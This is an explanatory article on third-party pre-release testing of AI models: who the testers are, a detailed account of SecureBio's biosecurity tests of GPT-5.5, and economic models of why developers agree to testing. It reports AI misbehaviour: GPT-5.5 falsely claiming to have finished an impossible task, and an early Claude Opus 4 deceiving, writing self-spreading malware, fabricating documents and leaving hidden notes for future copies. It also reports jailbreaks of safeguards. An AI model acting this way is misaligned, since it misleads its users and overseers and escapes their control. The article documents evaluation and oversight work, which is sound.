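# Third-party testing of AI systems before release: what it does to developers' decisions and what it can miss

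## What is third-party testing before release, and what happens in one test?

In third-party testing before release, an outside organisation examines an AI model before the public or paying customers can use it. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic gives the testers access for days or weeks. They look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, behaviour that nobody intended, and ways around the model's protections. They report their findings to the developer, which then decides whether and how to release the model. OpenAI arranged an early test for GPT-4 in 2023, and by May 2026 the US government had signed testing agreements with five developers.

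A third-party tester is any organisation outside the developer, public or private, that tests the developer's model. It may well take the developer's money. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company explains that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. Customers with early access are a different group. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses of that model before release, but they were trying out a product, whereas a tester looks for hazards. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model, describing its tests and safeguards.)

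A model keeps changing in its last weeks of development, so testers usually get a checkpoint, which is a version saved at one point in training. The released version may differ from the one they tested.

Third-party testing is voluntary in the sense that the developer can refuse it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, reported that no law requires third-party evaluations and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them to large developers. Consent matters more before release than after, because outsiders can't download an unreleased model kept on the developer's own servers. In June 2025, the nonprofit tester METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, which was possible because anyone can download those models.

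### Who tests, and what they test for

The field is small. One estimate quoted by NPR put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide, and the same six recur in system cards. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much work a model can carry out on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers or users do not share. SecureBio, a nonprofit, studies whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. Irregular, a security lab, tests how well models can hack. The other two are government bodies. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also began as an AI Safety Institute.

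These organisations test three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. One is capability: what the model can do if someone pushes it. Another is behaviour, or what the model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave. The last is the strength of the safeguards, the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get out of it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has examples of each:

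- **Capability.** UK AISI set the model loose on a simulated corporate network, a 32-step attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts; its predecessor GPT-5.4 never had. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 long hacking challenges, against 5 for GPT-5.4.
- **Behaviour.** Apollo gave the model a programming task that cannot be done. In 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have done it, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.
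- **Safeguards.** UK AISI tried to break the protections against misuse for hacking. After six hours of expert work it had a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew forbidden answers to every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied.

Tests of a model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour each call for a different version of the model. Testers measuring capabilities need the safeguards removed, since a refusal conceals whether the model could have answered. Developers sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version for this, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Testers of the safeguards need the full set of protections that the public will meet. Tests of behaviour need a checkpoint close to the final one, and they benefit greatly from access to the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI has given to several outside groups so that they could spot a model deliberately underperforming.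 A result from one kind of test is little guide to the results of the others. For example, a very capable model can be well guarded, while a weak model can have poor safeguards that may not matter much.

An evaluation is a set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. Red teaming is a search for ways a model fails or can be misused, and it depends on the tester's imagination.

### From an informal pilot to government agreements

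OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release. They came from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that the way it chose them probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. The outside testers included the Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that the model probably could not yet do so.

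That conclusion was based on limited access. The team tested several early versions of the model but not the one OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. It also could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task to see how capable it could become. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require both testing the final version and fine-tuning. The press and public nonetheless came to call the work an audit. METR eventually objected that this work, the best-known precedent for outside testing, was not oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the testing of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots, done under a non-disclosure agreement and with no formal expectation that the findings would inform deployment.

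Governments formalised the practice the following year. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

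Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* counts more than 40 evaluations completed by then, some on models that were still unreleased, and notes that developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The emphasis had changed since the 2024 announcement, which was about safety research and methods for reducing risk. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, and one of their stated aims is to keep the government informed about international competition in AI. NIST says officials renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives, so what a government tester looks for can change with an election.

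In September 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR described it as the first such partnership in the field.

### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by the function they serve for the company.

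In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, or check the reasoning from the results to a conclusion about safety. OpenAI used this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it planned to publish for anyone to download and alter. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so external reviewers, including METR, instead examined the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed parts of the procedure in response, and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others.

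*Robustness* covers testing by outsiders who use their own methods. The Forum's examples are METR's tasks for autonomous AI research and Apollo's techniques for detecting scheming. The developer's conclusion is stronger if an outsider reaches it by a different method, and if the outsider doesn't, the developer learns something it could not have learned from its own tests. The Forum also includes adversarial attacks on safeguards here.

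*Supplementation* means providing skills the developer lacks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only version. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and OpenAI used the scores in its own assessment.

Only the first two functions test a developer's claims. A specialist who fills a gap in the company's team is useful, but "tested by outside experts" can describe that work as well as an independent challenge, so readers of a system card have to check which one took place. The Forum adds that outside assessments complement internal processes and "do not replace" them. This is the view of the companies that run those processes, but it accurately describes current practice.

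### One test from start to finish: SecureBio and GPT-5.5

Testers do much of the work of a good test before the model arrives. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's testers write, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they connect to the model. They start with a light round of automated tests, which takes one to two weeks including the write-up. If the results are worrying, they move on to manual testing. For the most serious cases, they run several weeks of expert red teaming or trials that compare people working with and without the model's help.

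SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 was shorter than that. It was what the Forum calls a robustness assessment, and SecureBio used its own methods throughout. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026. For that week, OpenAI switched off the filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs for biological content. The model's refusal training stayed in place, so SecureBio measured its ability with one layer of protection still active. CAISI tested the same model for biological capability, and its access also included a checkpoint with reduced refusals.

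SecureBio ran each of four fixed question sets at least ten times on the later checkpoint, at a very high reasoning setting.

| Question set | What it measures | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problem-solving in virology laboratories (322 questions, some with images) | 52.0% | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard methods of any molecular biology laboratory | 56.2% | none |
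| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of special concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge held by a handful of experts (96 questions) | 53.2% | 4.9% |

Scores in the fifties are high compared with those of human specialists. On all four sets, GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist who had taken the test, except one who had answered only two questions of World Class Bio. The comparison is rough because specialists often answer only the part of a set that SecureBio assigns to them. On the virology test, GPT-5.5 also outscored every other model that SecureBio had tested.

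Comparing models is harder because they refuse different questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the pathogen test, but it answered fewer than one in ten questions, and its score covers only those. Nobody knows whether they were easier than the rest. SecureBio therefore reported refusals next to the scores and marked the models that refused often.

BioTIER, a further set of 542 prompts, measures refusal. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse some of these prompts and answer the rest, which cover ordinary biology. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 had. SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion from this, because the figure for GPT-5.4 included the effect of its filters, while the filter on GPT-5.5 was off.

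As well as asking the model questions to test its knowledge, SecureBio gave it software tools and multi-step jobs to see what it could carry out. One suite, ABC-Bench, has three tasks in DNA design, the screening of DNA orders and laboratory automation. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three and outperformed the median human specialist, but it didn't set a record on any of them and sometimes made trivial mistakes, such as indenting its code incorrectly. The other suite, ABLE, has nine tasks along a protein-design workflow that require the model to plan the work and use specialised biological AI tools.

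On most of the ABLE tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that too few clean runs remained for a firm conclusion. People reading the transcripts found that the model would decline a task, offer a harmless alternative, and then work on the alternative in a way that answered much of the original request. On one task, every run contained a refusal, but the model still earned points. SecureBio saw the same pattern in ABC-Bench. Counting refusals alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

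Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints. The model discussed concepts but mostly gave little practical detail. The scientists judged that this probably limits how much it helps a novice, though an experienced person might still benefit from high-level direction. Harmless-sounding framings sometimes weakened the refusals. The model's scientific reasoning impressed the scientists. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. It also misread a published paper and defended the mistake until one of the scientists pointed it out.

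SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help expert actors plan something sophisticated "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It had not systematically tried to jailbreak the model, and it said it did not know whether the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

### From the finding to the release

OpenAI received SecureBio's findings and put a summary of about a page into the system card. Most of the summary closely follows SecureBio's published report, including the uncomfortable conclusion about expert actors and the admission about jailbreaking, but it differs in two places. SecureBio wrote that the checkpoints' tendency to steer dangerous queries towards safer answers was consistent with earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.4, whereas OpenAI wrote that the new checkpoints had *stronger* guardrails than the previous leading model. SecureBio's remark that varying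 the prompt could weaken the refusals does not appear in the summary. These differences may have arisen because SecureBio gave OpenAI a different text from the one it published, but the two documents don't show whether it did. Someone who read only the card would be a little more reassured than SecureBio was.

The card also discloses that the tested checkpoints "differ slightly" from the released model, and that SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released one. (For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a checkpoint that SecureBio understood to be representative of the launch version.)

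It is harder to trace what OpenAI did with the findings. It classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a category in its own risk framework that brings extra safeguards. It also had expert red-teamers attack the biological safeguards, which is relevant to the question SecureBio had left open. The attackers got past the model's own refusals, but OpenAI reported that the final configuration, including filters, blocked every serious jailbreak that the campaigns had identified and verified. The card does not link any of these steps to SecureBio's report in particular. OpenAI had published the card by 24 April, about two weeks after SecureBio's access ended.

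The developer considers the tester's report and then decides whether to release the model. An internal OpenAI group judged GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards sufficient. Outside testers can give that group evidence and, within the limits of their contracts, publish what they found, but they can't veto the release. After UK AISI reported its jailbreak, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute could not verify that the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway and disclosed this in the system card.

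## Why would a developer agree to a test that it could refuse?

An outside test takes engineers' time in the last weeks before a launch and may produce a finding the developer would rather not have on file. Some of the largest developers agree to these tests anyway. Economists have studied the same choice since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary products that sellers know more about than buyers do. Their best-known argument is that a seller with a good product has to prove its quality, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who says nothing. AI developers only partly meet the conditions of that argument, and other motives probably matter more to them.

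### What silence costs

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost, so he can be vague but can't lie. If he promises at least six apples, buyers infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he promises nothing, they infer that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, however low it is.

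Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but may not falsify them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing fact is a bad one, so the salesman discloses everything.

An outside test could do for an AI developer what counting does for the apple seller, except that the test isn't free. In an invented example, each developer knows how safe its own model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally common. Customers pay $1 for each point of safety they expect. A test costs $10 and proves the exact score.

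If nobody tests, customers expect a score of 50 and pay $50. A developer with a score of 90 can do better by testing: it sells for $90 and keeps $80 after paying the tester. The same goes for everyone above 60. Once those developers have tested, the silent ones average only 30, so the price of an untested model falls to $30, and now testing pays for everyone above 40. The untested price falls again, to $20, which brings in everyone above 30. Economists call this process unravelling. It stops at a score of 20, where a developer gets $10 either way: $20 minus the fee if it tests, or the $10 that customers pay for a silent model. In general, if the test costs $c$, the cutoff $t$ solves

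$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 2c.$$

Four fifths of developers test, and nobody had to make them.

That result assumes that customers care about all of the harm. But much of the harm that outside testers look for would fall mainly on other people. A company that buys access to a model for its help desk would bear almost none of the harm if a stranger used the same model to plan a biological attack. Suppose customers bear a quarter of the harm, so that a point of safety adds only 25 cents to the price. The cutoff $t$ now satisfies $t/4 - 10 = t/8$, so it is 80. Four fifths of developers stay silent, including many whose models are fairly safe. If customers bore less than a fifth of the harm, even a developer with a perfect score would lose money by proving it.

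Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can detect withholding. AI customers mostly can't, because they don't know which tests a developer commissioned and so can't tell a withheld result from a test that never took place.

Unravelling can be incomplete even where conditions look favourable. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to publish their hygiene grades. Inspectors had already done the testing, and the restaurants knew the results. Yet Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58% of the subsequent inspections led to a published grade. Restaurants with bad results published less often, but the best A-grade restaurants also published less often than weaker A-grade restaurants. The researchers' preferred explanation is that some very clean restaurants withhold their grades to signal confidence. Incomplete disclosure is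 common enough that Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, made the failure of unravelling the first theoretical question of their review.

### When an alarm changes the decision

A test also informs the developer, which has to decide whether to release the model. Let $G$ be what the developer gains from releasing it, $L$ the loss that the developer itself would suffer if the model carried a serious hazard, and $p$ the probability that it does. Releasing brings in $G - pL$ on average and holding the model back brings in nothing, so the developer should ship if

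$$p < \frac{G}{L}.$$

The ratio on the right is the release threshold, the probability of a serious hazard above which the developer would rather hold the model.

Take a gain of 100 and an own loss of 500, which put the threshold at 20%. Before any outside test, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of the hazard, so it plans to ship. The tester's method raises an alarm in 80% of cases when the hazard is present (its sensitivity) and in 10% of cases when it is absent (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would carry the hazard and 80 of those would set off the alarm. Of the 900 without it, 90 would set off the alarm too. The probability of the hazard after an alarm is therefore

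$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{80}{170} \approx 47\%.$$

That is well above 20%, so the developer holds the model back. After a clean result, meaning the test doesn't find the hazard, the probability falls to about 2% and the developer ships. The developer's expected payoff is 50 without the test and 73 with it, so it should be willing to pay up to 23 for the test, even if nobody else hears of it.

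If the developer's own loss is 150 instead, the threshold rises to 67%, and the same alarm at 47% changes nothing because the developer ships with or without it. The hazard may be as dangerous to the world as before, but the developer bears less of the damage through lawsuits, lost customers or government action. A developer in this position might still agree to a test to please somebody else, but the result won't stop the release.

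A more reliable tester could change that. If sensitivity stayed at 80%, an alarm would raise the probability above 67% as long as the false-alarm rate was below about 4.4%. So developers with little to lose need very convincing evidence before they hold a model, and a method that often raises false alarms won't provide it.

Most developers also have cheaper options than holding back the model. If the hazard would cost the developer 150, its expected loss is 15 before the test and about 71 after an alarm. A safeguard that removes the hazard for 40 is therefore worth buying only after an alarm. This is why we should expect outside findings to lead to extra safeguards far more often than to cancelled releases. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.5 fits this pattern, since the company changed its safeguards after the UK AISI jailbreak and went ahead with the launch.

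### The case for not knowing

Unlike Grossman's seller, who knew how many apples he had, an AI developer often doesn't know whether its model poses a given hazard, and must first decide whether to find out.

This changes the effect of disclosure rules. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, summed up the paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose again that customers pay a full dollar per point, and now that a developer can learn its score only by spending $10 on a test.

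If developers must publish their test results, a developer that tests its system sells it at a price equal to its true score, which averages $50. A developer that doesn't test also sells at $50, since customers know that it isn't hiding a result. Testing costs $10 and doesn't raise the average price, so no developer tests.

Without a duty to publish, a developer can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. If nobody else tests, a system with no published score sells for $50. A developer that tests has an even chance of scoring above 50. If it does, its system sells for $75 on average. If it doesn't, it withholds the score and gets $50. Its average revenue is therefore $62.50, a gain of $12.50 for a test that costs $10. As more developers test, customers expect less of a system with no published score, so the gain from testing grows. In the end everyone tests, customers know that everyone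 has a score, and everyone publishes it.

If a point of safety is worth only 25 cents to customers, whether developers agree to testing depends on what customers expect. When no developer gets tested, being the first brings in about $3, which doesn't cover the $10 fee. When all the others get tested, customers assume the worst about a developer that refuses, and its price falls by $12.50, so it pays the fee. Either practice can last, and two groups of developers with the same economics could settle into opposite ones if their customers expect different things.

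Testing also costs some real developers more than others, and outsiders can't see those costs. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) includes this in its analysis. Some firms never test because it would cost them too much, and customers can't tell them apart from firms that tested and hid a bad result. Suppose half of all developers have never tested, the other half know their scores, and publishing is free. Customers then value a model with no published score at about 41, the weighted average of untested models (average 50) and models with hidden low scores (average about 21). Every developer that knows its score is below 41 withholds it and gets the price of a model valued at 41.

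A duty to disclose keeps firms from hiding bad results, but it also makes testing less valuable to them, so some stop testing. Polinsky and Shavell found that either regime can be better for society, because voluntary disclosure leads firms to produce more information while a duty to disclose makes better use of the information that exists. They could not find a simple rule for which effect is larger. They added that a regulator able to control how much firms test should also require disclosure, since firms could no longer respond by testing less.

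More testing is not always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that can raise the value of what is for sale from mere foreknowledge, and found that voluntary disclosure gives too much incentive to acquire information. A test that only moves customers from one developer to another may cost more than it is worth to society, but one that leads a developer to fix a jailbreak is much more likely to justify its cost.

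The kind of liability a developer faces affects its choice. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, such firms want to know their risk because they will pay for it. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. In their analysis, every firm takes just enough care to avoid paying, so the incentives to test and disclose are the same as with no liability. They studied harm to customers, but the reasoning also applies to harm to outsiders. Strict liability for harm to third parties would raise the developer's own loss, lower its release threshold and make it more likely to act on an alarm.

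Courts may also punish a company more severely if it knew about a danger. Take the developer with an own loss of 150, which ships regardless of what the tester finds. Suppose that an alarm on file would raise its loss to 250, because a court would treat the later harm as something it had ignored. Its threshold after an alarm drops to 40%, and it would now hold the model, as the court would want. But its expected payoff is 80 with the test and 85 without it, even before it pays the tester, so it will refuse the test if it can. Polinsky and Shavell mention disputes over undisclosed risks in litigation about drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco, so AI companies have many precedents for this concern.

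### How much would a certifier reveal?

The argument so far has assumed that the tester reports the true score, but testers have their own interests. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri studied certifiers who examine a product and then choose how much to tell the public. He showed that, in a class of settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

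The invented numbers help explain this. Suppose again that developers know their own scores, and that a single certifier sets its fee. If it publishes exact scores, it earns most by charging $25. Developers who score below 50 stay away and the rest pay, so it earns an average of $12.50 across all developers. Suppose instead that it publishes only the fact that a developer bought its certificate. If customers assume the worst of any developer without one, every certified model sells for $50, and the certifier can charge every developer almost that much. It earns nearly four times as much by telling customers nothing about which developers are safe. Even the lowest-scoring developers are willing to pay, because certified models all sell for the same price.

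Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn about quality. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) gives another reason for a certifier to disclose more. In its analysis, producers can improve quality, but they have no incentive to do so if the certificate looks the same whatever they do. This applies to AI, where developers choose how much to spend on safeguards.

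Coarse certificates are common. *Coarse Grades* reports that Underwriters Laboratory, which certifies products, typically keeps its exact test results confidential and awards a pass or fail label. The paper also compares two American energy labels: the voluntary Energy Star shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide gives the actual energy use and expected cost.

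Sellers often prefer to be tested. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied sellers who don't yet know their quality and can choose which test to take, which is close to an AI developer's position. They concluded that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a social planner could improve on this by raising the standard for a pass. Sellers also face a trade-off in choosing how tough a test to take, which Gill and Sgroi described in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*. A soft test is easier to pass, but passing a tough one does more to change people's minds.

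A certifier can also profit from vagueness by leaving some sellers untested. The profit-maximising certifier in *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) does this, and the untested sellers provide the cover that Polinsky and Shavell described. A regulator who cared about transparency would prefer a less precise test that more sellers take.

Who asks for the test also matters. Stahl and Strausz (2017) pointed out that a missing certificate suggests the seller has something to hide when the seller decides whether to get one, but is uninformative when the buyer decides. If governments or large customers commissioned AI tests themselves, developers would lose an opportunity to signal confidence, and an untested model would no longer look suspicious.

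So far the main AI testers have revealed more than Lizzeri's monopolist would. SecureBio published scores, refusal rates and doubts about GPT-5.5, without setting a pass mark. It isn't a monopolist, and it doesn't sell certificates whose value depends on every developer wanting one. Testers could face more pressure to be vague if testing became a large commercial business or if regulators began asking developers for certificates.

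### Who has agreed to testing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared outside testing at eight developers in November 2025, working partly from the companies' own answers to a survey.

| Developer | Model | Outside testers reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, CAISI and UK AISI |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research |
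| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several organisations, none of them named |
| xAI | Grok-4 | Commissioned, according to the company, but not named |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Meta | Llama 4 | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek | R1 | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

Five of the eight reported some outside testing, and only three of those named a tester. Naming matters for the disclosure argument, which depends on claims that buyers can check. "Independent experts tested our model" is a weak signal if nobody can ask the experts. (xAI and Google DeepMind have since signed agreements with CAISI, so both now have at least one named tester.)

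The pattern in the table seems closest to the two self-sustaining habits in the example, where some developers face an audience that expects a test and others don't. Under full unravelling, silence would hurt a developer, so Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba should have followed the others unless they expected very bad results. Among the Arizona restaurants, the best performers could do without the proof, but OpenAI and Anthropic named more testers than anyone else even though they already had plenty of attention from customers. Eight companies are too few to establish this explanation, and the table doesn't record whether any customer held a developer's silence against it.

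This practice is much rarer among the specialised models that biologists build. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, compiled a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, nearly half of them for engineering proteins or designing small molecules. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% reported an evaluation of whether the model could do something dangerous. These figures include in-house work, so the share with an outside test must be even smaller. They also depend on what developers wrote down, and Epoch used AI tools without dedicated human annotation for all but 72 of the entries. Even so, the errors would have to be large for risk assessments to be common among these models.

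General-purpose language models from the leading companies account for 60% of the entries with risk assessments. Excluding them leaves about a dozen models with risk assessments, out of more than a thousand. These include Evo 2, a model of genomes from the Arc Institute, and Google's AI Co-Scientist.

The economics of the disclosure argument barely apply to universities, which produce the vast majority of the models in the database. Most earn no revenue from their models, so a clean result has no sales to increase, and the researchers who use a protein-design tool would bear little of the harm if somebody misused it. In the terms of the example, the price of safety is close to zero, and no developer tests at that price. A university lab might also have trouble paying for a test or finding a tester with time to spare.

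### Other reasons to say yes

Customer pressure therefore explains little of the testing that takes place. It is probably weakest for the hazards that the best-known testers examine, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, because customers bear little of the harm. Some other motives better explain why developers agree to those tests.

The simplest reason is expertise. A developer may lack virologists or experienced hackers and want to borrow them, which the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. In the release formula, such a developer has enough to lose that an alarm would change its plans, and it sincerely wants a better estimate of $p$ than it could make itself. It can use that estimate even if the results stay private, so this motive gives it no particular incentive to publish them or to let the tester choose the questions.

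CAISI can also test models in classified environments, using secret intelligence about weapons programmes that commercial testers can't draw on. The wish for government goodwill probably explains a good deal too, since a developer may hope that cooperating will earn it government contracts or keep compulsory rules away. Companies seldom admit to such hopes, so it is hard to say how much they matter. But they would make testing attractive even to a developer whose release threshold is so high that no test result would stop a release.

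Whether liability encourages a developer to agree to testing depends on the legal details. A record of outside testing can help a developer argue that it took reasonable care, but it hurts that argument if it contains a warning the developer ignored. A developer therefore has reason to agree if it expects a clean result and to refuse if it suspects problems.

Competition also matters, because holding a model usually means delaying it, and the relevant gain is what the developer earns by launching now instead of later. In the example with an own loss of 150, an alarm made a fix worth up to 71. If the fix takes a month and a month's delay costs 40, the developer should make it, but if a competitor is about to launch and the delay would cost 90, the developer ships the model as it is. Competition has less effect on the decision to test, because testing can run alongside other work. SecureBio,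 for example, had GPT-5.5 for only a week. But acting on a bad result is expensive, so a developer in a close race may prefer to avoid getting one.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the timing of a release mathematically, though it doesn't include outside testing. The developer moves first and chooses the length of a "pre-release" period, in which defenders, such as software companies, can use a new AI model to find and repair security flaws before attackers get access to the model. A defender and an attacker then race over the same flaws, in rounds of one week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to build a working exploit, either by finding the flaw or by working backwards from the patch once it is out.

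Because the attacker's route is shorter, giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help the defender much. In the calibrated game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's welfare almost unchanged. Giving the defender a head start does help. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer's best choice is a head start of 24 weeks, which lowers the attack frequency to 0.27. Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, and Mozilla reportedly used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

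The figure of 24 weeks is an estimate. It depends on the probability that each side in the game completes each step in a given week, which nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts and estimate these probabilities from benchmark results and system cards. The panel put the weekly chance of building an exploit at 14% with Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. When the researchers varied the estimates within the range of the panel's disagreement, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. But five roles played by one model may share the same mistakes, which this check can't detect.

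The game also leaves out much of what makes a developer hesitate. It has only one developer, so no rival can launch during the head start, and that developer counts the defender's welfare in full as part of its own payoff. In the Mythos case, the 24-week head start raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, while the delay subtracts 1.2 from the developer's payoff. A developer that counted only a quarter of the defender's benefit would gain 0.87, less than the 1.2 it would lose from the delay, though a shorter head start might still leave it better off.

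## Has outside testing changed what developers released?

Outside testing has led developers to repair the safeguards on several models, but it has had much less visible influence on whether and when they released those models. Developers have credited testers with fixes to filters, monitoring and product security, and Anthropic redesigned a safeguard system after one finding. No developer in the cases below said that it withheld a model because of an outside test. The biggest interruptions of 2026 followed a government order, a security breach and a company's own evaluations.

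The release threshold gives reason to expect something like this, since a developer usually loses far less by making a repair than by giving up a release. But the developer may have planned the repair before the test, or imposed a restriction for reasons unrelated to the tester, so the order of events matters in judging whether the test caused the change in each case.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

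Apollo Research gave the bluntest warning, after Anthropic hired it to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published Apollo's conclusions at length in the model's May 2025 system card. Apollo found that the early version used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. Apollo still advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally".

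Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, but not the version Apollo had tested. It wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the problems to the early version's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business customer sets for every conversation. Anthropic's staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only training dataset containing harmful system prompts. They doubted that this was the whole cause and had to change the training in several ways before the model complied only rarely.

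Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests of the final model. It relied on its own automated audits of similar scenarios, and concluded from them that the model now behaved roughly like other models already on the market.

Apollo advised against releasing that version of the model, and Anthropic did not release it. But by Anthropic's account, Apollo confirmed a problem that was already known. Only a repeat of Apollo's tests could have independently confirmed that the fix worked, and Anthropic published none. The tests also had weaknesses. Most of them told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and their artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co., made it hard to say how the model would behave in real use.

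Fortune (2025) reported the advice within days of the launch, but it took the story from Anthropic's own system card.

### Repairs to safeguards in 2025

Government testing had more effect that year. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began in May to attack the company's protections against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

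UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check for forbidden content. UK AISI thought the safeguards were much stronger by the end. Getting past every layer then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

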